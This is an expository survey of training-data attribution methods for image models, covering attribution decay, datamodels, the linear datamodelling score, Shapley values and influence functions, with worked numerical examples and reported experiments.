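In August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford published a study of image generators in *Nature Communications*. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), they built each generator as an ensemble of many small diffusion models and trained each model on a different part of the data. To remove a training image, they switched off the models trained on it. This left exactly the system that would have existed without the image. Because the other models stayed the same, the comparison added no new training noise.

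Researchers trained 24 ensembles on datasets of 256 to more than 160,000 images. For each generated picture, they removed the pieces of training data one at a time and recorded the largest change that any removal caused. This change shrank as the dataset grew, following an inverse power law, a pattern they call attribution decay. The pattern held whether they measured differences in pixels or in meaning. In the largest datasets, they could often remove every image by a given artist without changing the picture. *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) reproduces one of their examples, which leaves out each of 744 artists in turn.

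The removal is exact for an ensemble, but averaging over many small models could itself weaken the effect of any one image. Dai and Gifford therefore trained 1,282 separate models at a small scale, and an image's effect still decayed as the training set grew. The decay also persisted when they removed the same fraction of the data at every size, so it isn't just a result of each image being a smaller share of the data.

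Dai concludes that if no single removal changes a picture, it makes little sense to attribute the picture to any one piece of data. The two near-identical photographs show the limit of this argument, since removing either one alone has no effect, but the network fails when both are removed. When Yavuz asked about a similar case, a generator trained without any of David Hockney's paintings, Dai replied that it might still produce something like *A Bigger Splash* from parodies and glimpses of the painting in other images. A picture can therefore depend heavily on a group of images even if it doesn't depend on any one of them.

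For classifiers, the evidence of decay is less direct. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, measured how much adding one example $z$ to a training set of size $k$ lowers a classifier's loss on new data. The average reduction closely followed

$$\psi_k(z)\approx\frac{c(z)}{k^{\alpha(z)}},$$

where $c(z)$ and $\alpha(z)$ differ between examples. The exponent $\alpha$ was often between 1 and 1.5. With ten times as much data, an example's contribution falls to a tenth if the exponent is 1, but to about a thirtieth if it is 1.5. The most useful examples in a small dataset may therefore not be the most useful in a large one. The formula fitted CIFAR-10 well, but Covert and colleagues tested simpler classifiers, not convolutional networks, and measured the overall loss. An image can contribute almost nothing to the overall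 loss and still decide one prediction.

Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet results suggest that a single image can matter even in a large training set. Each of their networks trained on about 900,000 images, more than five times the 160,000 in Dai and Gifford's study, yet 1,298 test images had a single training image that raised accuracy on them by 15 percentage points or more. The other 97% of the test images had no such training image, as attribution decay predicts. For a classifier, an image's influence probably depends on how many similar images the training set contains, not on the set's total size. Adding a million photographs of ordinary huskies would make each photograph of an ordinary husky matter less, but the only photograph of a swimming husky could matter as much as before.

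## Removing groups of training images

Leave-one-out effects can be zero even for images that a prediction depends on, as with the two near-identical photographs in the previous section. Suppose the training set contains two copies of its only photograph of a swimming husky, and a network needs at least one of them to recognise another swimming husky. The network will still recognise that husky if one copy is removed, but not if both are.

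The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, so it is positive when the predicted label is right and negative when it is wrong. Suppose the training set has two copies of an image, and the husky's margin is 2 if at least one copy remains and −1 if neither does. Removing either copy alone doesn't change the margin, so the two leave-one-out effects add up to 0, but removing both lowers the margin by 3.

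### Adding up single effects

Most attribution methods give each training image one influence score and assume that a group's score is the sum of its members' scores. This assumption, called additivity, removes the need to search over groups. There are about 10⁴⁰ ways to choose ten images from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, but under additivity the most influential ten are the ten with the highest scores.

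*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) examines how adding individual scores fails in linear regression, even when every score is exactly right. In amplification, a group's effect is much larger than the sum, as with the two copies, and in cancellation it is smaller. In one of the paper's examples, the two data points with the largest individual effects, both positive, have a smaller joint effect than one of them has alone. The sum also overstates the effect when a prediction needs two different images at once. If removing either image lowers the margin by 3 and removing both lowers it no further, the sum is 6 but the true effect is 3.

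On real data, summed influences can still be a useful guide. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that they correlate strongly with the actual effects of groups but consistently underestimate those effects. The paper left open whether this holds for neural networks. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) also concludes that related training examples usually have a much larger effect together than their individual effects suggest.

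*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term for every pair of images in the group. In principle, this can represent the effect of removing the two copies, with a term of 0 for each image and 3 for the pair. With three copies, however, removing any two would still change nothing, so only a term for all three would capture the effect.

### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, kept the sum but found the scores in another way. Instead of removing single images from the full training set, they trained networks on many random subsets and looked for scores that predict the results:

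1. Choose a test image $x$ and draw $m$ random subsets of the training set, each containing a fraction $\alpha$ of the images.
2. Train a new network on each subset $S_j$ and record its margin $f(x;S_j)$ on the test image.
3. Write each subset as a list $\mathbf{1}_{S_j}$ with one entry per training image, 1 if the subset contains the image and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Fit a linear function that predicts the margin from the list.
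5. Test the function on new subsets.

The fit in step 4 minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(w_0+w\cdot\mathbf{1}_{S_j}-f(x;S_j)\big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the influence score of training image $i$. The last term is a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, since a prediction is unlikely to depend on all 50,000 images. Without the penalty, 300,000 networks gave a less accurate datamodel than 10,000 networks with a well-chosen penalty.

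For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and his co-authors trained 300,000 nine-layer ResNets on random halves of the training set. Each took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so a single processor would need about two months to train them all. The team trained another 2.85 million networks on subsets of other sizes. They could use the same networks for every test image, because they only had to record the networks' margins on each one. They used margins instead of recording whether each answer was right because, for more than 30% of test images, the networks were either all right or all wrong, which would leave no variation to fit.

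The test of the datamodels used new random halves of the training set, with 100 networks trained on each half and their margins averaged. Across all the test images, the correlation between predicted and actual averages was above 0.99. Some of this agreement comes from easy images having high margins whatever the subset, but the relationship was also close to linear for the individual images plotted. Averaging removes most of the training noise, so the result applies to the training procedure rather than to any particular network.

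### What a linear function does with duplicates

No linear function can represent the two copies exactly. With random halves, the best fit gives each copy a weight of 1.5 and predicts these margins:

| Copies in the subset | Actual margin | Predicted margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.25 |

The datamodel correctly predicts that removing both copies lowers the margin by 3. It wrongly predicts that removing one lowers it by 1.5.

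The prediction for the pair is correct only by coincidence. With $k$ copies, each one matters only in subsets that contain none of the others, which happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^{k-1}$. Each copy therefore gets a weight of $3(1-\alpha)^{k-1}$, and the predicted effect of removing them all is $3k(1-\alpha)^{k-1}$, while the true effect is always 3.

| Copies | 10% subsets | 50% subsets | 75% subsets |
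|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 0.06 | about 0 |

Large subsets hide the effect of a large group because at least one copy nearly always remains. Small subsets reveal the group but, in this example, exaggerate its effect. Ilyas and colleagues expect the same for ordinary photographs. If a training set has many pictures of planes against blue sky, a datamodel fitted on large subsets may give each a weight near zero, even if their combined effect is large. For one CIFAR-10 test image, the datamodel fitted on 10% subsets found a set of near-duplicates that the one fitted on 50% subsets missed. But small subsets also leave out many other images, so when a prediction depends on just a few unusual ones, the fit may attribute some of their effect to the others.

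Datamodels are most useful if they can also predict the effect of deliberate removals, which are very different from random halves. Ilyas's team removed between 10 and 1,280 images from the full training set, choosing them by five different rules, and trained 10 or 20 networks after each removal, depending on the rule. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in the margin was 0.98, probably in part because larger groups tend to have larger effects. In a more demanding check, the team removed up to 2,560 images with weights of zero, and the margin barely changed, as predicted.

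The team could not explain why a linear function works so well for deep networks. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) partly explains this by proving that the effect of deleting a group, averaged over random training subsets, equals the sum of the individual influences plus a residual. Adding up individual influences therefore works on average when the residual is small, but the result can still be badly wrong for a particular group.

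### The smallest set that flips a prediction

One can also look for the smallest group of training images whose removal makes the network misclassify a test image, instead of scoring groups. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, suggest that a small group indicates a fragile prediction, and that someone could contest a decision by arguing that the examples in the group are mislabelled or irrelevant. Their experiments used simple text classifiers.

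Trying every group is impossible, so Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels to narrow the search. For each of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, they removed the 10 training images with the highest weights, then the top 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280, and trained 20 networks each time. They then interpolated between these sizes to estimate how many images they would have to remove for the average margin to reach zero.

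When they retrained without the estimated sets, only 67% of the test images flipped. After they enlarged each set by 20%, the figure rose to 92%. The enlarged sets had these sizes:

| Training images removed | Share of test images flipped |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 40 | 20% |
| Fewer than 100 | over 25% |
| 250 or fewer | about 50% |

The paper's introduction gives a slightly lower figure for the last row, fewer than 200. Even 250 images are only 0.5% of the training set, although CIFAR-10 has just 5,000 images per class. The choice of images matters, because the best of the other rankings tested needed more than 600 removals to flip 20% of the test images. For the test images that did flip, the sizes are upper limits, since the datamodel might have missed a smaller set.

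Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, tried a much cheaper ranking. They trained one network without labels, used its features to compare images, and removed the training images of the same class that looked most similar to the test image. The results for 100 CIFAR-10 test images were:

| Ranking | Flipped by removing fewer than 500 | Flipped by removing up to 1,280 |
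|---|---|---|
| Similarity, from one network | 23% | 55% |
| Datamodels, from 10,000 networks | 23% | 31% |

Datamodels estimated from all 300,000 networks still found smaller sets than similarity did, so they must contain information about the training procedure that resemblance alone does not provide. Extracting that information takes a great many networks. Similarity also worked on ImageNet, where datamodels would have needed too much computation. Of 30 test images, 4 had their predictions flipped by removing fewer than 16 training images, and 16 by removing fewer than 130, about a tenth of a typical class.

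Mislabelling training images has a stronger effect than removing them. Ilyas and colleagues changed the predictions for half of their test images by mislabelling 35 training images for each one, using the label of the strongest wrong class. But the new labels also add evidence for the wrong class, so a prediction may be easy to overturn this way even if no small set of training images was necessary for it.

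### The linear datamodelling score

Finding removal sets requires retraining for every test image. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) is a cheaper test, because the same retrained networks can check the scores for all test images. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, define it for any method that gives training image $i$ a score $\tau_i$:

$$\text{LDS}(x)=\rho\Big(\big\{f(x;S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big).$$

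The subsets $S_j$ are random and all the same size, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. A method's score is the average of $\rho$ over many test images. Park and colleagues report that 100 to 500 networks are enough to estimate this score.

Suppose a method gives four training images the scores A = 5, B = 3, C = 1 and D = 0, and an experimenter retrains on four subsets of two:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Margin after retraining |
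|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 2.0 |
| A and C | 6 | 2.4 |
| B and D | 3 | 0.9 |
| C and D | 1 | −0.5 |

The two orders agree except that the top two subsets have swapped places. Two ranks are therefore off by one, and the LDS is

$$1-\frac{6\,(1^2+1^2)}{4\,(4^2-1)}=0.8.$$

Doubling every score would leave the LDS at 0.8. Subtracting 2 from every score would too, because each subset has two images and every sum would fall by 4. But C and D would then have negative scores. A high LDS therefore doesn't show how large an image's effect is, or even whether the image helps or harms the prediction.

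*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) treats a high linear datamodeling score (LDS) and accurate influence values as separate goals, and uses a different algorithm for each. It also fixes all the randomness in training, because noise in the retrained margins lowers the LDS even for a method with perfect attribution scores.

Random subsets are also a poor test of small groups. If each subset leaves out 1% of the training images, both copies of the husky photograph will be missing from about one subset in 10,000. A method could fail to detect the pair's influence with almost no effect on its LDS. Singla and colleagues therefore consider targeted removals a better measure of whether a method is useful for debugging. A high LDS is still good evidence that a method can predict the effect of random changes to the data, and researchers often use the LDS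 to rank methods.

### Shapley values: dividing the credit

A score of zero for both copies correctly predicts the effect of removing either one alone, but it seems unfair if the scores decide who gets paid. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) starts from three conditions for fairness. An image that never changes performance, whatever other images are present, should get zero. Two images that always make the same contribution should get the same value. If total performance is the sum of several measures, an image's value should be the sum of its values for each measure.

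They state that only one formula satisfies all three, apart from a constant factor. It is the Shapley value from game theory. With the usual scaling for $n$ training images, it is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{G\subseteq S\setminus i}\frac{V(G\cup\{i\})-V(G)}{\binom{n-1}{|G|}},$$

where $V(G)$ is the performance of a network trained on $G$. An equivalent description is to add the images to an empty training set in random order, retrain after each addition, and average the improvement that image $i$ brings over all possible orders.

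If $V$ is the husky's margin, the first copy added raises it by 3 and the second adds nothing. Each copy comes first half the time, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5. With five copies, each would have a value of 0.6, and the total would still be 3. In this example, the Shapley value is the average of the datamodel weights over all subset sizes, which explains why the total doesn't depend on the number of copies.

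Computing the formula exactly would mean training on every possible subset. Ghorbani and Zou instead add images in random orders, stopping once performance is close to that of the full set and treating later contributions as zero. They tested the values by looking for mislabelled examples in three datasets, starting with the lowest values. This found the errors sooner than ranking by leave-one-out effects, which was little better than inspecting examples at random for two of the three models.

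Ghorbani and Zou mainly measure performance on a whole test set, though the third condition allows a separate value for each test image. In either case, an image's Shapley value is its share of the credit and doesn't predict the effect of removing that image. The average gives equal weight to every training-set size, including sizes too small to produce a network anyone would use.

### An information score for subsets

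Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a group $G$ by how much more uncertain the output for a test image would become without it:

$$I(G;x)=H\big[f(x)\mid S\setminus G\big]-H\big[f(x)\mid S\big].$$

$H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A single trained network gives one definite output, so the method approximates the network by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each output a mean and a variance. Two images count as similar if the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights are similar for both images. The score is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the variance without the group to the variance with it.

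Suppose the variance for the husky is 1 without either copy, 0.091 with one and 0.048 with both. Removing one copy from the full set then gives a score of 0.32, while removing both gives 1.52, far more than twice as much. The score therefore reflects the pair's combined effect, which a sum of single scores cannot do.

The variance depends only on the images and the network's gradients, not on the training labels. Changing a training image's label from "husky" to "wolf" would not change its score if the gradients stayed the same. The score is also never negative. The method therefore finds images that reduce the uncertainty in the network's output, but it does not show which label they make more likely.

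Tailor and colleagues tested the method on a case where they knew which training images were responsible. They added a small pattern to the corner of 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, with a different pattern for each class, and changed the labels so that the network learned to misclassify images with the pattern. For each altered test image, 50 training images carried the same pattern. The method ranked all 50 in its top 50, while TRAK, Park and colleagues' gradient-based method, found fewer than 1% of them. The 50 images act much like copies of one another, which may explain why a method that estimates the effect of removing single images did so badly. Simply comparing features from a late layer found 98.5% of them, so this task did not need a group score.

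The paper also presents a variant that measures how much the network would learn from a group if it trained on nothing else. This variant treats duplicates in the opposite way. The first copy of the husky photograph scores 1.20 and the second adds only 0.32, so a program that picks images one at a time will probably choose something different next. When Tailor and colleagues used the variant to select 500 CIFAR-10 images for training, the network reached 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for a random selection. The original score did markedly worse because it ranks images by how much damage their removal does, not by how well they work as a training set.

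## Influence functions

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect of a training image using only the finished network, whereas datamodels and Shapley values require training many networks on different subsets of the data. It uses the first and second derivatives of the training loss to work out how the network would change if that image counted for slightly more or less.

Influence functions come from robust statistics, which studies how far a few bad data points can distort a result. Frank Hampel formalised the "influence curve" in 1974, and Dennis Cook published a method for detecting influential observations in linear regression in 1977. The early applications were small. Koh and Liang, who brought the technique to neural networks in 2017, mention one with 24 data points and 10 coefficients.

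### From a small extra weight to a missing image

Take the average training loss and give one training image $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The best network weights are then

$$\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta).$$

With $\epsilon=0$, this is the ordinary network $\hat\theta$. With $\epsilon=-1/n$, the extra term cancels the image's own share of the average, which leaves the network trained without it. The influence function measures how fast $\theta_\epsilon$ moves at $\epsilon=0$ and extends that movement in a straight line:

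1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\frac1n\sum_i\nabla L(z_i,\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\theta_\epsilon)=0$.
2. Differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon=0$. The result is $H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss.
3. Solve for the rate of change: $\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.
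4. Removing the image is a step of $-1/n$, so the weights change by about $\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.
5. Multiply this change by the gradient of the network's confidence $f$ in its prediction for a test image. Reversing the sign gives the influence score:

$$f(\hat\theta)-f(\hat\theta_{-z})\approx-\frac1n\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

If the confidence is minus the loss on the test image, the two minus signs cancel and the score is $\frac1n\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. A positive score means removing the training image would make the network less confident, so the image helps the prediction. Koh and Liang's basic formula has the opposite sign because it describes adding weight to an image. Papers use different sign conventions, so a reader has to check which one each paper uses.

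### The mean of four numbers

The mean of a set of numbers is a simple example of a model fitted to training data. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, the value of $\theta$ with the lowest average loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$ over the four numbers. At $\theta=4$, the gradient of the loss for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the second derivative is 1. The formula therefore gives an estimated change in the mean of ¼ × (−6) = −1.5 when the 10 is removed. The true change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

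The gap arises because the formula approximates a curve with a straight line. With an extra weight of $\epsilon$ on the 10, the exact optimum is $(4+10\epsilon)/(1+\epsilon)$.

| Share of the 10's weight removed | Exact change in the mean | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.154 | −0.15 |
| 50% | −0.857 | −0.75 |
| 100% | −2 | −1.5 |

Each number contributes to both the gradient and the curvature of the loss that the mean minimises. Removing the 10 removes its gradient and a quarter of the curvature, but the influence formula still uses the Hessian of all four numbers. Dividing its estimate of −1.5 by the remaining ¾ gives exactly the true change, −2. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* shows that this correction, a Newton step with the Hessian of the remaining data, is exact for any quadratic loss.

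For a mean of $n$ numbers, the estimated effect of removing one number is $(n-1)/n$ times the true effect, which hardly matters when $n$ is 50,000. The error can matter more when a model has about as many weights as training images, because a single image may then supply much of the curvature in some direction. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) multiply each image's estimate by $1/(1-h)$, where $h$ measures that image's share of the curvature ($1/n$ for a mean). They tested this on logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layers, using features from trained networks. Ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effect of removing images, while the corrected estimates were close to the results of retraining.

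Estimating the effect on a prediction adds a second straight-line approximation. Suppose the mean is used to predict a test value of 5. Its loss is ½, and the gradient of that loss is −1. The influence score of the 10 is ¼ × (−1) × (−6) = 1.5, which is positive because the 10 pulls the mean towards 5. Removing the 10 lowers the mean to 2 and raises the loss to 4.5. The true effect is therefore 4, so the score has the right sign but is much too small.

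### What the Hessian contributes

For logistic regression with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the score is

$$\frac{y\,y_{\text{test}}}{n}\,(1-p)(1-p_{\text{test}})\;x_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}x,$$

where $x$ is a training image, $y$ its label and $p$ the probability that the model gives to that label. An image that the model finds hard, with $p=0.6$, counts forty times as much as one with $p=0.99$ if everything else is equal. Mislabelled and unusual images therefore tend to have large scores.

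Without $H^{-1}$, the last factor would measure how much the two images overlap. Koh and Liang left $H^{-1}$ out for a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Since pixel values are never negative, every 7 appeared to help a test image of a 7 and every 1 appeared to harm it. With $H^{-1}$ included, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

The Hessian can reverse a score, as in a network with two weights where the loss has curvature 1 along the first weight and 0.01 along the second. The training image has the gradient (1, 1) and the test image has the gradient (1, −0.1). Multiplying the gradients entry by entry and adding gives 0.9, so the training image seems to help. Dividing each product by its curvature before adding gives 1 − 10 = −9 (leaving out the factor $1/n$), so the image does harm. Changing the second weight barely changes the loss on the other images overall, so removing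 one image can shift that weight a long way. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) likewise finds that removals cause the largest changes along the flattest directions.

In a deep network, some curvatures are zero or negative, so $H$ may have no usable inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to every curvature. With $\lambda=0.01$, the score in the example changes from −9 to about −4, and with $\lambda=1$ it becomes +0.4, so the damping constant can determine whether an image counts as helpful or harmful. Many methods also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a closely related matrix that has no negative curvatures for the usual losses.

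### Inverting a matrix too large to store

The Hessian of a network with ten million weights has 100 trillion entries, so Koh and Liang avoid building it. A program can multiply the Hessian by a vector $v$ in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, since $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along $v$. The program uses these products to compute $s=H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ once for each test image. It can then score every training image by taking the dot product of the image's gradient with $s$.

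One way to find $s$ is to use the conjugate gradient method to minimise $\tfrac12t^{\top}Ht-t^{\top}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ over vectors $t$, since the minimum is at $t=s$. Each step needs a pass over the whole training set, which is slow for large datasets.

The second way uses a series:

$$H^{-1}=I+(I-H)+(I-H)^2+\dots$$

For a single curvature of 0.5, this is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which adds up to 2, the inverse of 0.5. Each step can use the Hessian of one randomly chosen image instead of the average over all images. The series converges only if the program first scales the loss so that the curvatures are small enough. It converges slowly in flat directions. For a curvature of 0.01, the answer should be 100, but the first 100 terms add up to only 63. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that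 stopping early acts like extra damping. They also found that the flat directions contribute a good deal to the accuracy of the scores.

Kronecker factorisation requires less computation but is less accurate. The K-FAC method treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian by the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, while the two factors have two million between them. Inverting the factors separately inverts the whole approximation. EK-FAC refines the method by correcting the curvatures afterwards. For convolutions, both methods must also assume that derivatives at different positions in the image are unrelated, which is rarely true.

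The choice of Hessian approximation affects the results. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) reports that methods that approximated the Hessian more accurately had higher linear datamodelling scores (LDS). EK-FAC scored higher than K-FAC, and methods that do not factorise the matrix scored higher than both. However, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports no clear benefit from the EK-FAC correction in small language models.

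The simplest shortcut is to treat every layer except the last as fixed. The problem then becomes logistic regression on the network's features, where the theory largely holds. But the scores leave out a training image's effect on the earlier layers. Feldman and Zhang's experiment with retraining only the last layer suggests that this can be most of the image's effect.

### Koh and Liang's tests

Koh and Liang first checked the formula on logistic regression with 55,000 MNIST digits. They chose a misclassified test image and removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn, retraining the model each time. The predicted and actual changes in the loss matched closely, even when they estimated $s$ from fewer random samples than there were training images.

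"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" also tests the method on a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights, trained on a tenth of MNIST. After 500,000 steps the network had still not converged and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so the paper adds damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss was 0.86. The experiment measured the actual changes by removing one image at a time and continuing training from the finished weights for 30,000 steps, instead of starting again from random weights. The comparison therefore leaves out the effect of different starting weights, one of the main ways retraining can differ.

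This network also used a smooth function (tanh) in place of ReLU. The derivation needs second derivatives, and ReLU has no second derivative at its corner. In a separate test on a linear classifier whose loss has such a corner, the estimated influences were far too large. When Koh and Liang computed the influences with a slightly rounded version of the loss, their correlation with the results of retraining rose to 0.95.

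Their best-known experiment compares two classifiers trained to separate dogs from fish, with 900 ImageNet photographs of each. One was Google's Inception v3 network with only the top layer trained. The other was a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which compares images by the distance between their pixels. Both correctly labelled the same test photograph of a fish, but for different reasons:

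| | Kernel classifier | Inception |
|---|---|---|
| Influence and pixel distance | Fell towards zero with distance | Only weakly related |
| Fish in the training set | Mostly helpful if close in pixels | Some helpful, some harmful |
| Dogs in the training set | Mostly harmful if close in pixels | Some helpful, some harmful |
| Two most helpful images | Superficially similar pictures | Showed the distinctive features of clownfish |

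A training image of a dog can help a network recognise a fish. In the logistic regression formula, the two labels have opposite signs, so the dog image's score is positive when the last factor is negative. This happens when the dog's features are in effect the opposite of the fish's. When the classifier learns that those features indicate "dog", it also learns that their opposites indicate "fish".

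Because only the top layer was trained, the comparison avoids most of the difficulties of applying influence functions to deep networks. It shows which photographs mattered given Inception's existing features, but not which ones produced the features that detect clownfish markings.

Koh and Liang used the same setup for a more demanding test. Differentiating the influence formula with respect to a training image's pixels shows how to alter that image to raise the loss on a test image. They made changes too small to see, retrained the top layer and checked the network's prediction for the test image. Altering a single training image was enough to flip the prediction for 335 of the 591 test images that the network had classified correctly, and altering ten was enough for all but one. Since these predictions came from retrained networks, the derivatives clearly carry information about the real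 effect of the training data.

Another experiment, again with a logistic regression, used hospital records, and the cause of the model's errors was known beforehand. Removing 20 of the 24 children from the training data left four, three of whom had returned to hospital. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

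### Three premises

The derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single optimum, that training has reached it, and that removing an image is a small change. Deep networks usually violate the first two assumptions, and removing a group of images can violate the third.

Suppose a network has two weights, $a$ and $b$, that affect the output only through their product, and the best product is 6. Then 2 × 3, 1 × 6 and countless other pairs are equally good. Moving between them does not change the loss, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the Hessian has no inverse. Retraining from random weights may end at a different pair each time. The formula describes only the neighbourhood of the pair that training found, so it is closer to continuing from the finished network (a warm start) than to starting again (a cold start).

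If training stopped early, continuing it without one image changes the network both because the image is gone and because the network has trained for longer. Suppose a program is learning the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 4, but training stops when it has reached 5. Removing the 10 and training to the end gives 2, a change of −3, but finishing training with the 10 included would have changed it by −1 anyway. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) observed the effect of longer training on ImageNet in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They trained a ResNet-50 for two more passes over the full training set. Its accuracy hardly changed, but the loss on one test image fell by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of one image among 1.2 million.

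Removing one image from a large dataset is usually a small enough change for the estimate to be accurate, but removing a group may not be. If both the 3 and the 10 are left out, the estimated change in the mean is −1.25 and the true change is −2.5. The estimate is half the true value instead of three-quarters, because half of the curvature is gone. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* reports strong rank correlations between estimated and actual effects, from 0.89 to 0.99, in tests with 1,700 groups per dataset, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data.

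All of these models were logistic regressions, and the high correlations are not guaranteed. When the estimated quantity is a mean, every group of the same size needs the same correction, so the influence estimates rank those groups correctly even when the estimated effects are the wrong size. In a model with many weights, the correction is largest for groups whose removal leaves few similar images in the training data, such as both copies of an otherwise unique photograph. The paper includes an example with artificial data in which the influence estimate and the more accurate Newton step have opposite signs.

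### Are the estimates fragile?

Basu and colleagues tested influence functions on progressively larger networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, where the network was small enough to compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, and 0.51 without it. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when they widened the hidden layer from 8 units to 50, and it fell as they added layers. Approximating the Hessian made only a small difference, so the approximation was not the main source of error on Iris.

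For image classifiers, the table gives the rank correlations between the influence estimates and the results of retraining for the 40 most influential training images. The networks were trained with weight decay, and the correlations are given for the test image with the highest loss and for one with a median loss.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
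|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The small network is much like the one Koh and Liang used, and their result held up. But even in this network, the correlations dropped sharply for training images with lower scores. On ImageNet, they were below 0.15 for both test images tried.

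Each number in the table comes from one test image and 40 training images. Two unrelated rankings of 40 items typically have a correlation of around ±0.16 by chance, so the lowest values are hard to tell apart from zero or from one another. The overall decline with depth is clearer than any single comparison. Weight decay did not reliably raise the correlation. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for the highest-loss image in ResNet18 was 0.69 without weight decay and 0.42 with it.

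Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation, and concluded that the earlier trend may have come from too few repetitions. They also questioned the testing method. When they continued training an MNIST network without one image, the loss fluctuated instead of settling, which suggests that the network had left the minimum the estimate describes. Two sets of estimates could also have the same rank correlation of 0.85 with the true effects, even though only one matched those effects apart from scale.

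The last objection matters less if the goal is only to rank training images. The first two are more serious, and they fit earlier experiments in which noise between training runs often exceeded the effect of one image. If the measured effects are mostly noise, even a perfect estimate would correlate poorly with them. But Epifano's team also found poor agreement for LeNet and VGG13, and they could not say exactly where or why the tests fail. Their results weaken the claim that depth itself ruins the estimates, but do not show that the estimates are accurate for large networks.

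### An accurate answer to another question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divide the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

- **Warm start:** the estimate describes continuing from the finished network, not starting again.
- **Proximity:** damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
- **Non-convergence:** retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
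- **Linearisation:** the formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- **Solver:** the program only approximates the inverse Hessian.

They argue that only the last two are errors. The other three arise because the formula describes something other than retraining, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $g(x;\theta)$ be the network's outputs and $\theta^s$ its finished weights, whether or not training had converged. When image $z$ is removed, the PBRF gives the weights

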